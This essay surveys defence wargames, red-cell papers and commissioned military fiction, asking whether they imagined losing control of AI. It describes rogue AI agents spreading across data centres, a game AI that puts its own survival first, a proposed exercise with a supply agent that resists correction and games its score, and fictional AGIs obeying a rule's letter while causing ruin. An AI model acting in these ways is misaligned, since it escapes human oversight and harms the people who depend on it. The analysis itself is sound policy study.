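Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places. Only the fourth run was made up entirely of current or former officials, and the third had one official and nine junior analysts.

This affects how reliable the findings are. Many players said that the United States hadn't worked out a plan for such a crisis. A junior analyst at a think tank can't know that, because the plan might be classified. A former deputy secretary is more likely to know, though their knowledge may be out of date. The most reliable results are therefore those that Smith and colleagues report for all four runs, such as the wish for a back channel, because they hold for the officials' run too. Players in only one run pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. This is a good point, but readers can't tell whether officials or analysts made it.

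The officials weren't typical either. RAND first invited people whose current or most recent office dealt significantly with AI policy, then added people from other agencies with national security duties and people whom invitees and its own experts recommended. It deliberately mixed technical experts with policymakers who were merely interested in AI. Officials with no interest in the subject were unlikely to come, although some of them would make decisions in a real crisis.

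RAND paid for the work from its operating income and from gifts. Besides Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, its supporters include Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations and that its own centre initiated the research. No evidence contradicts this. But RAND doesn't mention the choice of scenario in its assurance about donors, and that choice guaranteed that loss of control would come up in this exercise.

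### The rest of RAND's series

Robot Insurgency is one of the nine scenarios in RAND's "Day After AGI" series, which had reached 52 sessions by October 2025. A later RAND web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Smith and colleagues justify the series on the grounds that they think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They think American policy will more likely develop through crises, and if so, officials should at least rehearse responding to them. Girven likewise describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

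In RAND's other reported scenarios, people are the main source of danger. *Two Moonshots* is about a Chinese bid for AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance, which makes sense whether or not AI helped design the virus.

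The European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran with the same method featured FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. The model was dangerous because it followed the instructions of criminals, who used it for large-scale cyberattacks. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials responded as members of a cabinet.

Robot Insurgency therefore stands out among the published reports, but RAND hasn't published results for most of its sessions, so outsiders can't tell how unusual it is within the whole series. RAND may have run many more sessions on loss of control. Girven mentions "rogue intelligent agents" as one of several kinds of crisis players have faced, alongside economic disruption and geopolitical flashpoints.

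### Intelligence Rising and the roll of the dice

RAND's game treated the AI agents as an event, and no one played them. Players could propose an electromagnetic pulse, but nobody could respond for the agents by moving to other data centres or offering a truce. A team playing Beijing would have responded, and Green's experiments suggest that such responses are what make role-play better than thinking alone. They are hard to provide for an AI with no known aims. Game designers have tried leaving the outcome to dice and a facilitator, as well as having a player control the AI.

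Intelligence Rising is a simulation game about the race to develop AI, played with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team can take two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and divides its AI research effort among projects. Teams may keep some of this secret from one another.

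Nobody plays the AI. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of system in the game, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe, and the facilitator narrates what follows. Several teams often reach this point on the last turn. Each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe.

That rule makes a close race more dangerous than a clear win. If *k* teams deploy and each system has a chance *s* of being safe, the chance that all the systems are safe is *s*^*k*. When *s* is 80 per cent, that chance is 64 per cent with two teams and about 51 per cent with three. The games can't confirm that real races work this way, because the designers wrote the rule. But a planner who worries only about coming second could learn from it that winning the race doesn't protect a country from a rival's unsafe system.

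The players' choices are more informative than the dice rolls. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered a team the option to wait when it was about to deploy, but no team waited because of imminent safety concerns. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in almost every game at least one team championed AI safety. Some groups did agree to pause AI development earlier in the game, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

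Knowing the danger evidently didn't stop these players at the end of a race. It may not stop a minister either, but the game probably exaggerates the problem. A player on the last turn loses nothing real by taking the risk, and after several hours most people want to see how the story ends.

The facilitators designed Intelligence Rising partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, but after four years of watching losing sides attack the leader out of fear, they had become much more worried about war between states. They had also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

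Players tended to focus first on data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially before the release of ChatGPT, and usually turned to catastrophic risks later in the game. This shift is only weak evidence that role-play helps people discover those risks, because the AI systems in the game become more powerful as it goes on.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They completed their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. The other groups came from universities, think tanks, training courses, AI companies and insurers. The list has no category for armed forces or governments, though three groups are listed as "other".

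### Giving the AI a player

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks one participant in its game to play the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing this role in a game with about a dozen people. Others played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which Adler's AI became more capable and better at training its successors.

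Adler began by rolling dice to find out what his AI valued. The AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for people if the two conflicted.

Rolling dice for the AI's aims partly addresses the complaint that the organisers just make them up, because no one chooses the aims for a particular game. But someone still has to list the possible aims and set the odds. If half the aims on the list are misaligned and all are equally likely, about half the games will have a misaligned AI, whatever the true chance is.

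When a person plays the AI, it can hide its intentions, bargain and react to what the humans do, none of which RAND's silent agents could do. But Adler admits that he is "not actually a superintelligence", so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. Beating him should therefore give the humans little reassurance, while losing to him should worry them more, because a human mind was enough to defeat their precautions. Even then, the facilitator may have been too generous about what the AI could do.

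In one version of the game, the US government was deeply worried about AI and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. When China's government was the worried one instead, the AI won easily, because China had too little leverage to get a pause by itself. The rivalry between states therefore mattered a great deal even with a misaligned AI in the game.

The forecasts behind the game are partly circular. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used about 25 tabletop exercises, trend data and feedback from more than 100 people to write a scenario in which AI surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Adler's game took its pace of progress from that scenario. The exercises can help forecasters notice consequences they had missed, which *AI 2027* gives as one reason for writing a detailed scenario. But if a later game assumes the scenario's pace of progress, AI becoming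 superhuman in that game is not further evidence that it will in reality.

### A loss of control that might not be one

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis simulation at a symposium in Washington. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, along with weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

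Participants played US departments and agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. The published account mentions no one playing the AI. Participants never had clear information about whether control had been lost, and an AI player might have given them the answer.

These players began with a suspected AI failure and then had to deal with a foreign power, whereas RAND's players began with a suspected foreign attack and ended up dealing with an AI. They could easily have spent the rest of the session on China, a familiar problem for the CIA and the State Department. The institute says they struggled with checking intelligence, containment and proportionate responses, but it doesn't report what they decided.

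One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The practitioners in the 2026 survey made a similar complaint. The institute had briefed the participants on its AI risk research before the simulation, so their concern about loss of control wasn't spontaneous.

### The four questions

The four-question test gives these results:

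| Exercise | Did loss of control appear? | Who introduced it? | Was it already in mainstream defence analysis? | Did it change the conclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Yes, as a fact in turn 2 | RAND's designers | Yes | Yes, players asked for a back channel to Beijing and a way to attack the agents |
| Intelligence Rising | Yes, through a safety roll | The game's designers | Not when the games began in 2020 | It influenced the facilitators' advice, but no team delayed deployment |
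| AI Futures Project | Yes, with a player as the AI | The designers, using dice to set the AI's aims | Yes, by the time of Adler's game | It decided who won, but any effect on policy is unknown |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Possibly, as an ambiguous incident | The hosts | Yes, since RAND had raised it with senators two weeks earlier | It informed the institute's later research, but the players' decisions are unknown |

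The designers introduced the danger in every case. The players deserve credit for what they did with it, and they did quite a lot with it in Robot Insurgency.

Intelligence Rising has the best claim to being early, because its designers were asking people to think about unsafe advanced AI in 2020, when few in defence were doing so. But the designers worked outside defence and were already worried about AI risk, so the game is better evidence for inviting outsiders than for using role-play to discover risks.

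There appears to be no public example of a defence ministry game in which officers came up with the idea of an escaped AI on their own, though a ministry may have run one in secret.

### What a designed crisis can show

An emergency planner simulates an earthquake to find out whether the hospital's generator works, not to teach participants that earthquakes happen. RAND's exercise is useful in much the same way, because it led officials to look for options they didn't think they had.

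It also showed them which questions they would need to answer first. Players said they would want to know whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or because someone intended it to. People had to ask a very similar question about the AI models in the incidents of summer 2026.

The exercise is not evidence of how likely such a crisis is, because RAND's designers chose the number of deaths, how fast the agents spread and the week between turns. Many players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but Smith and colleagues attribute this conclusion to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. If RAND had started turn 2 with agents in only three data centres, the players might have been much more hopeful.

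The list of gaps also depends on the scenario. Players asked for backups and shutdown switches because the attack had hit physical machines. If the agents had quietly manipulated bond markets, the players would have asked for something else, so spending a whole budget on one list would be a mistake. Requests that recur across several scenarios are a better guide, and RAND plans to look for them.

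A simple way to test whether a gap matters is to replay the game with the gap filled. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency with players who can trace the attack quickly, or in a country that has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If players who can trace the attack still argue for an hour about China, their problem is not a lack of information. RAND would need to run each version more than once, because different players may also reach different conclusions.

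### An AI that an officer could play

A defence headquarters could rehearse losing control of AI with the supply agents it already plans to rely on, rather than a rogue superintelligence. A logistics officer would play the agents. The organisers would give her the agents' scoring rule and a list of the accounts they can use, and tell her to get the highest score she can. She wouldn't need a theory of how machines think, and she would probably start dropping difficult requests within a few hours to raise her score.

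If the staff noticed and tried to close one of her accounts, she would have a reason to keep it, because she would score worse without it. The staff would then find out whether they knew how to close it and whether fuel still reached the brigades afterwards. She would be resisting correction because of an ordinary goal, which sceptical colleagues would find harder to dismiss as science fiction.

A language model could play the part instead, as one played Beijing in the CSIS game. It would be more like the real agents than any officer is. But it has probably absorbed many stories about rogue AI, and it might act one out instead of routing fuel.

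An officer with the scoring rule would still pursue the objective the engineers wrote down, whereas a trained system may have learned a different one, like the agent that ran to the right whether or not the coin was there. The organisers could imitate this by secretly changing the officer's rule. The staff might believe that she earned points for meeting each unit's needs when she earned them for each truck that left the depot. The two rules would lead her to do almost the same things for the first few rounds. After that, the staff would have to work out from the deliveries alone that something was wrong, because no facilitator would announce it in turn 2.

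## Red-cell papers and commissioned fiction about AI

A writer can use a memo or short story to explore how a headquarters might lose control of its AI supply agents, whereas rehearsing it would take several officers a day. Governments keep most contrarian memos secret, but the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, publishes a series modelled on the CIA's Red Cell. From 2019 to 2023, the French defence ministry also commissioned science-fiction writers to imagine future wars. The published work includes arguments against the idea of an AI race, a pirate nation and a landscape that kills people, but it doesn't seem to include an AI that its owners can't control.

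### The Stimson Center's Red Cell

In *The Red Cell*, the Stimson Center calls its series a devil's advocate approach to American foreign policy. The authors are outsiders who sign their names and seem to believe what they write, so most are probably authentic dissenters rather than devil's advocates in the strict sense. If Nemeth is right, that should make them more persuasive. It also means the series can challenge only assumptions that its authors already doubt.

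Three of the papers appear to be mainly about AI. The earliest is the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, which David Bray, a fellow there, wrote around the start of 2025. Bray disputes the assumption that officials drafting export controls need to consider only geopolitics, and argues that they should also ask how an adversary could exploit the rules. Russia, for instance, took advantage of strict American controls on space technology by marketing its own rocket engines as the option with less paperwork. He proposes a standing red team of people and AI systems to examine every technology policy before the government issues it. The AI would trace supply chains and simulate adversaries' responses, and people would check that it hadn't missed anything new.

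Bray thinks such a team could have predicted that China would restrict exports of gallium and germanium in December 2024. This is a weak test, because by his own account China had already restricted both metals by 2023, and an official who remembered that could have made the same prediction without AI.

Bray treats AI as a tool throughout his paper. He discusses restrictions on developing and deploying AI only as rules that adversaries may evade. He expects the red team's AI to overlook things sometimes, but he doesn't consider that it might pursue the wrong objective.

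In July 2025 the US government published a plan called "Winning the AI Race". Max Scott, a former American diplomat who had also worked in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, argued in response that nobody could win. His paper, *Beyond the Space Race*, criticises the comparison with the Cold War race to the moon. Everyone could see when an astronaut had landed there, whereas AI improves continuously and has no obvious end point. AGI can't be the finish line because researchers don't agree on what it is, and Scott suspects that it will be "more of a gradual realization". He also expects any lead to be short-lived. He would rather governments helped poorer countries to take part, through better connections, local AI education and more representative training data.

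He is right that the race has no finish line, but that doesn't mean there is no competition. Companies compete for decades without one, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in a war even if historians never agreed on who won the race.

Scott mentions "existential risk" once, in a list of warnings that also includes surveillance and inequality. He then complains that speculative scenarios drive much of the public anxiety about the future. He cites a 2024 report for the US government that recommended banning the release of frontier models' weights (the numbers needed to run them), but doesn't explain what danger the ban was meant to prevent.

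The omission is interesting because Scott oversaw the deployment of some of the highest-risk AI models at Microsoft, so he presumably knew about misalignment. But he was answering a plan about winning a race, and he could make his case without raising it. A commander who borrows a machine-learning specialist should therefore choose his question carefully. If he asks whether the rival is ahead, he may get an expert answer that doesn't address his own agents.

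The most recent of the three papers is *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), published on 27 January 2026. Klaassen and McDonald accept that there is an AI race but dispute the belief that the country with the best frontier model will win it. They think the winner will be the country that puts good-enough AI to work across its economy, and that China may be years ahead. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, while only 40 per cent of American and European firms have made AI part of their work. They also cite a poll in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States and other Western democracies.

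Klaassen and McDonald conclude that the West needs to earn the public's trust. They recommend independent evaluation of AI systems, extensive testing for failures before release, more say for citizens and protection for workers. They expect people to resist AI if these measures are missing, so they think progress depends on safety.

Klaassen and McDonald mention misaligned AI in one sentence of their paper, which reports that elite Chinese university students ranked it last among existential risks, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They use this to illustrate the confidence that helps China adopt AI quickly. A red cell could have treated the survey as a warning. If the students are wrong, a country that shares their confidence will install a faulty system in many ports and hospitals before anyone notices. The testing that Klaassen and McDonald recommend could reveal such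 a fault, but only if the testers were looking for it.

Their paper is still a challenge to the Department of War, which published its AI strategy in the same month. Klaassen and McDonald want AI in wide use soon, as the department does. But the department sees many safeguards as delays, whereas they think that cutting corners would eventually slow adoption. A devil's advocate in the Pentagon could use their argument but would have to adapt it, because soldiers can't refuse to use a system as easily as consumers can.

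Criticism of the race was not new by then. Four months earlier, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, had examined how competition for AGI could affect international stability. It considered whether the uncertain period before AGI arrives might be the most dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller published their own case against an all-out race three months after Klaassen and McDonald.

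The Stimson authors disagree with one another. Bray wants to use AI to compete better, Klaassen and McDonald want to compete at something else, and Scott wants to stop treating AI as a competition. But none of them focuses on a different danger, for example by arguing that a country has most to fear from its own AI systems. Even Scott, who moves furthest from the state-rivalry framing, proposes fairer cooperation between countries on a technology that he assumes will work.

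### China in 2041

An earlier but still recent exercise by two former top CIA officials left AI out altogether. Stein (2024) reported on it in January 2024 in *China Red Cell Projects Beijing Triumph*. In the scenario described in The Cipher Brief's *What Might a CIA-Tasked Red Cell on China Tell Us*, China has overtaken the United States as the leading power by 2041, and the red cell has to explain how.

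This is almost a premortem that opens with "We lost to a rival", and it gives the kinds of reasons that opening would prompt. China managed the succession after Xi Jinping, courted the global south, used TikTok to shape opinion abroad and got round Western limits on advanced chips. Meanwhile, Americans quarrelled, their debt grew, their schools declined, their armed forces struggled to recruit and their allies stopped relying on them. The former officials conclude that Americans had seen the signs since the early 2020s and failed to act. Planners at Central Command similarly accepted their red team's doubts and changed nothing.

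The exercise covers 17 years of technological competition without mentioning AI, although ChatGPT had been available for 14 months. It presents its scenario as deliberately dark but not inevitable, and as meant to provoke thought. Few people in Washington can have needed persuading in 2024 that China was a serious competitor, but the passages on American failings were probably less comfortable to read.

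### Science-fiction writers at the French defence ministry

The French ministry tried to escape familiar thinking by hiring people with no military experience. Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), in *La Red Team Défense*, give the programme's own case for this. France needs more than 20 years to develop a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, and the submarine then patrols for about 30, so one designed from 2022 onwards will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. Planners' usual methods rely heavily on past events, and most military forecasts have failed. A science-fiction writer can start from something planners consider unthinkable and work out what would follow, without first having to show that it is likely.

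The writers had creative freedom and played the role of France's future enemies. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, asked them to surprise the military and to explore possibilities that it had not seen or did not want to see.

The Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information de la conférence des présidents sur la résilience nationale* (2021) is the transcript of a hearing at which Emmanuel Chiva, whose Defence Innovation Agency ran the programme, explained how it worked. A call for candidates brought 1,200 replies, about half usable, and the agency ended up with a Red Team of around ten authors, scriptwriters and illustrators. A Blue Team of officers and officials steered the writers towards subjects of interest to the ministry and later had to propose responses to their scenarios. Chiva said that the Blue Team neither controlled nor censored the writers.

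Université PSL, a Paris university, recruited and coordinated the participants. *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023), an assessment for the think tank Ifri, puts the budget at more than two million euros and lists three further teams, for academic expertise, coordination and scientific advice. More than 50 scientists and other experts had helped by the end.

The writers proposed four themes, and the armed forces, the procurement agency and the ministry's strategy directorate chose two for the first season, "massive asymmetry" and "a world of decoys". Writers with security clearance also worked on secret scenarios, and the minister decided whether to declassify them.

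### The eight published scenarios

After a demonstration "season zero" in December 2020, the programme ran for three seasons and presented its last scenarios in June 2023. Université PSL's *Red Team Defense*, *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios* and *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* name all eight published scenarios and summarise the six from the numbered seasons.

| Season | Scenario | What happens | Part played by technology |
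|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P-Nation; Barbary Pirates 3.0 | Climate refugees' floating slums grow into a pirate nation, and soldiers' brain implants are open to hacking | A tool that enemies can misuse |
| 1 | Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold | Europeans live in separate virtual realities, and French soldiers must evacuate a city | A social force |
| 1 | The Sublime Porte Reopens | Very fast missiles and the networks built to stop them lock several states in a stalemate | A weapon and a shield |
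| 2 | After the Carbon Night | Soldiers rescue scientists from rebels while using very little energy | A tool in short supply |
| 2 | An Ecosystem War | Genetic engineering turns nature into deadly green zones | It escapes human control, but it is biological |
| 3 | The Space Rush | Governments and companies fight over resources in space | A tool |
| 3 | Facing the Hydra | Implants give civilians instant military skills, creating an army that never runs out of soldiers | A tool that leaves people's wills alone |

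None of the published summaries describes an AI acting beyond human control, though several of the scenarios could easily have included one. In *Les Nouveaux Pirates*, the booklet for season zero, Denis-Rémis and Minvielle describe a network of brain implants that the French military brings into service in 2032. The network compensates for human failings by helping connected units make decisions, and it lets soldiers control equipment remotely. The Ministère des Armées lists the hacking of neural implants among the dangers in the early scenarios. It would have been a small step to include a network that steers soldiers towards the wrong objective without being hacked.

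In Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold, 90 per cent of Europeans belong by 2040 to "safe spheres", communities that each see their own version of reality. Chiva described them as bubbles of augmented-reality services that suit each person's interests. The army then needs several years to disable the most virulent ones. The scenario involves a loss of control, but the spheres persist because their members like them, not because a machine resists. It is closest to the worry among IST's respondents that people will gradually cede agency to AI, though the summary doesn't say whether AI runs the spheres.

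*Facing the Hydra* rules out a related danger in advance. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Menaces du futur* (2023), the skills that the implants provide have no influence on anyone's will. Yet the implants later become powerful enough for their wearers to act almost as a single organism. A devil's advocate would start with the premise that the will is unaffected and ask how the wearers could know that their wishes were still their own.

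An Ecosystem War is essentially a loss-of-control scenario, in which people alter living things for specific purposes and the effects become uncontrollable. The Ministère des Armées' *La Red Team Défense dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces* (2022) compares the result to a "green Chernobyl" that the army has to manage. If the runaway technology had been an AI, the scenario would have resembled Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran nearly three years later.

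The team can't have lacked the imagination to do so. Virginie Tournay, a sociologist who worked on the first season, had already published *Civilisation 0.0*, a 2019 novel in which an AI monitors and regulates the behaviour of all humanity until it breaks down. The Connexion's *Sci-fi writers help French army imagine wars of future* listed robot soldiers among the possible subjects. When a member of parliament asked whether the team considered events that nobody had intended, Chiva replied that a threat didn't have to be deliberate. But when asked about his main worries, he spoke of AI as a means of showing people a reality that doesn't exist, which is a worry about people using AI to deceive.

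### The army as the last capable institution

Eric Sangar, a political scientist at Sciences Po Lille, thinks the scenarios challenged the army much less than the ministry claimed. In *How military forecasting projects can promote exceptionalist militarism* (*Security Dialogue*, 2025), he argues that they confirm the army's view of itself. He summarised the argument for the Peace Research Institute Oslo in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025).

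Sangar's main example is Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold, in which civilian institutions are powerless as society breaks apart, and the army dismantles the safe spheres and restores a shared reality. He takes it to imply that soldiers can deal with the country's present problems and civilians can't. He calls this "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify more influence by claiming that only they can meet an existential threat. He finds this troubling because relations between French officers and politicians were already tense. The head of the armed forces had resigned in 2017 after a public dispute over the budget, and in 2021 retired generals had signed an open letter warning of civilisational collapse.

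Sangar also notes that the scenarios circulated widely. The ministry published them with videos and illustrations, the first book became a bestseller, and reviewers often praised the stories as plausible. He thinks the involvement of scientists gave the fiction undeserved authority.

Parts of the scenarios fit this reading badly. In PSL's summary of Chronicle, French soldiers intervene on the orders of the European Union and later assist the previous authorities. They have unreliable information, people distrust them, and they must persuade the public that their mission is legitimate. In After the Carbon Night, the soldiers may run out of energy before the monsoon. They are hardly all-powerful, but Sangar's argument doesn't require them to be, because it depends on who gets the task of rebuilding society. His claim about the public is weaker. Good sales and friendly reviews show that people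 enjoyed the books, but not that they became more willing to give soldiers political power.

On Bastille Day in 2026, Atlantico's *Et si l'armée était le seul endroit où l'on est encore capable* asked whether the army was the only place in France where people could still think ahead, and cited the Red Team as an example. That comes close to the attitude Sangar describes, though one headline doesn't establish a trend. Part of Atlantico's explanation was also practical, since weapons programmes last for 30 years.

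If Sangar is right, an uncontrolled military AI would have been an awkward subject, because the army would have caused the emergency and civilian engineers might have had to rescue the army. In the published summaries, the danger to the army comes from pirates, rebels, hostile powers or a damaged environment, and never from a French military system that works as its engineers built it.

### What the programme changed

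Chiva insisted that the project was "not a gimmick", and its supporters can reply to Sangar that it changed how the ministry thinks. Fayet and Férey found some support for this among people who work on foresight in the ministry, who told them that the scenarios had "opened the chakras" of the hierarchy and acted as "itching powder" on neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how people think. These are insiders' impressions, but in the same assessment Fayet and Férey also criticise the programme, describing it as partly a marketing tool and reporting that its scenarios had not spread through the whole ministry.

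The scenarios are difficult to judge by whether they come true. *The French army's Red Team program* (Michaud, 2025) describes the stories as a bet that readers will react to an imagined danger early enough to prevent it. If no pirate nation ever appears, the ministry may have prevented one or the writers may have been wrong.

What readers did next is a better guide. In 2021 the Defence Innovation Agency paid for a study on how to counter a threat from one of the secret scenarios. Chiva didn't identify the threat, so we can't tell whether it involved AI. In March 2022 the French army's doctrine centre published a research note on intelligence work in safe spheres (CDEC, 2022). The note shows that at least one scenario gave officers something to work on, and that they took from it a new environment for the familiar job of intelligence work.

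### Whether the commission brought the enemy back

Fiction did much to free the writers from a focus on rival states. Only The Sublime Porte Reopens is mainly about a war between governments, and its governments have ancient names such as Troy and Carthage. By comparison, five of RAND's eight futures were mainly about state power. The French writers also drew on climate change, genetic engineering and a kind of loneliness, none of which is tied to a particular enemy.

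The commission put soldiers back into the scenarios instead. PSL explains that every scenario had to cover the strategic, operational and tactical levels on which armed forces plan. A platoon has plenty to do in a jungle rescue, but almost nothing to do against an AI that has copied itself to data centres on three continents. A writer who needed a tactical scene could reasonably have chosen another danger.

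The ministry's choice of themes may have mattered too. If it chose two out of four every season, it turned down six, and an uncontrolled AI could have been among them. Roussié and colleagues also wanted the scenarios to be plausible, because otherwise readers would argue only about whether they could happen. That is reasonable, but it favours scenarios that readers already find believable. Before ChatGPT, many officers would probably have found a floating pirate city more believable than software that resists correction.

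Fayet and Férey report that some officials found 2030 to 2060 too distant, and they think the published scenarios were harder for the ministry to use because they did not name existing adversaries. Acting on these criticisms would have pushed the programme back towards states. Planners can certainly do more with a scenario about Russia in 2032 than with one about Troy in 2043, but such scenarios would have been more conventional, and naming today's adversaries would have left the writers less room for a danger that did not come from a country.

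Some scholars doubt that such fiction is meant to produce dissent. *The Seers and the Guards* (2026), a conference paper based partly on 18 interviews, covers the French programme and a series of American military graphic novels. It argues that the stories help Western armed forces agree on which "emerging" threats matter, and that they encourage politicians and young people to adopt military priorities. If so, their function is almost the opposite of a red team's, which is to challenge shared assumptions.

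A military publisher can nevertheless accept a story about uncontrolled AI. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson imagines an American AGI and a Chinese one destroying each other within hours. Neither can harm people directly, but together they ruin nearly all advanced technology and return humanity to seventeenth-century conditions, and neither country is sure who won. The story illustrates misalignment well, because the AGIs seem to follow the letter of a rule against hurting people while wrecking the technology people depend on.

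Rivalry leads to this disaster in Zweibelson's story. China gets its AGI in 2027, partly by stealing from American companies, and Washington seizes control of its own industry in the same year. The story supports both the conclusion that the United States should guard its laboratories better and the conclusion that neither country should have built AGI, so a staff that read it would still have to discuss which one applied to its own plans.

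### The four questions

| Work | Did loss of control or misalignment appear? | Who introduced it? | Was it already in mainstream defence analysis? | Did it change the conclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief, China in 2041 | No | Nobody | Not yet, though Bengio had raised it with senators | No |
| Stimson Center, hybrid red teams | No | Nobody | Only just, as RAND was publishing on it in early 2025 | No |
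| Scott | Only as "existential risk", in passing | Scott | Yes | No |
| Klaassen and McDonald | Only in a survey result | Klaassen and McDonald | Yes | No, they used it as a sign of trust in AI |
| Red Team Défense, published scenarios | Not for AI in the summaries, though engineered nature escapes control | The writers, in the case of nature | No | Not for AI |
| Zweibelson | Yes, two AGIs fight beyond human control | Zweibelson | Unclear | Yes, it decides how the story ends |

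These works are very few and not independent of each other, since eight of the stories come from one French programme and three of the papers from one American series. The secret French scenarios could also change the result. A ministry has good reason to classify a story about a flaw in its own weapons or software, so the missing scenarios may well be the ones in which a French system disobeys. The ministry could release the titles of the themes it rejected without revealing any such flaw, and outsiders would then know whether the writers had ever proposed a story about an AI that no one controlled.
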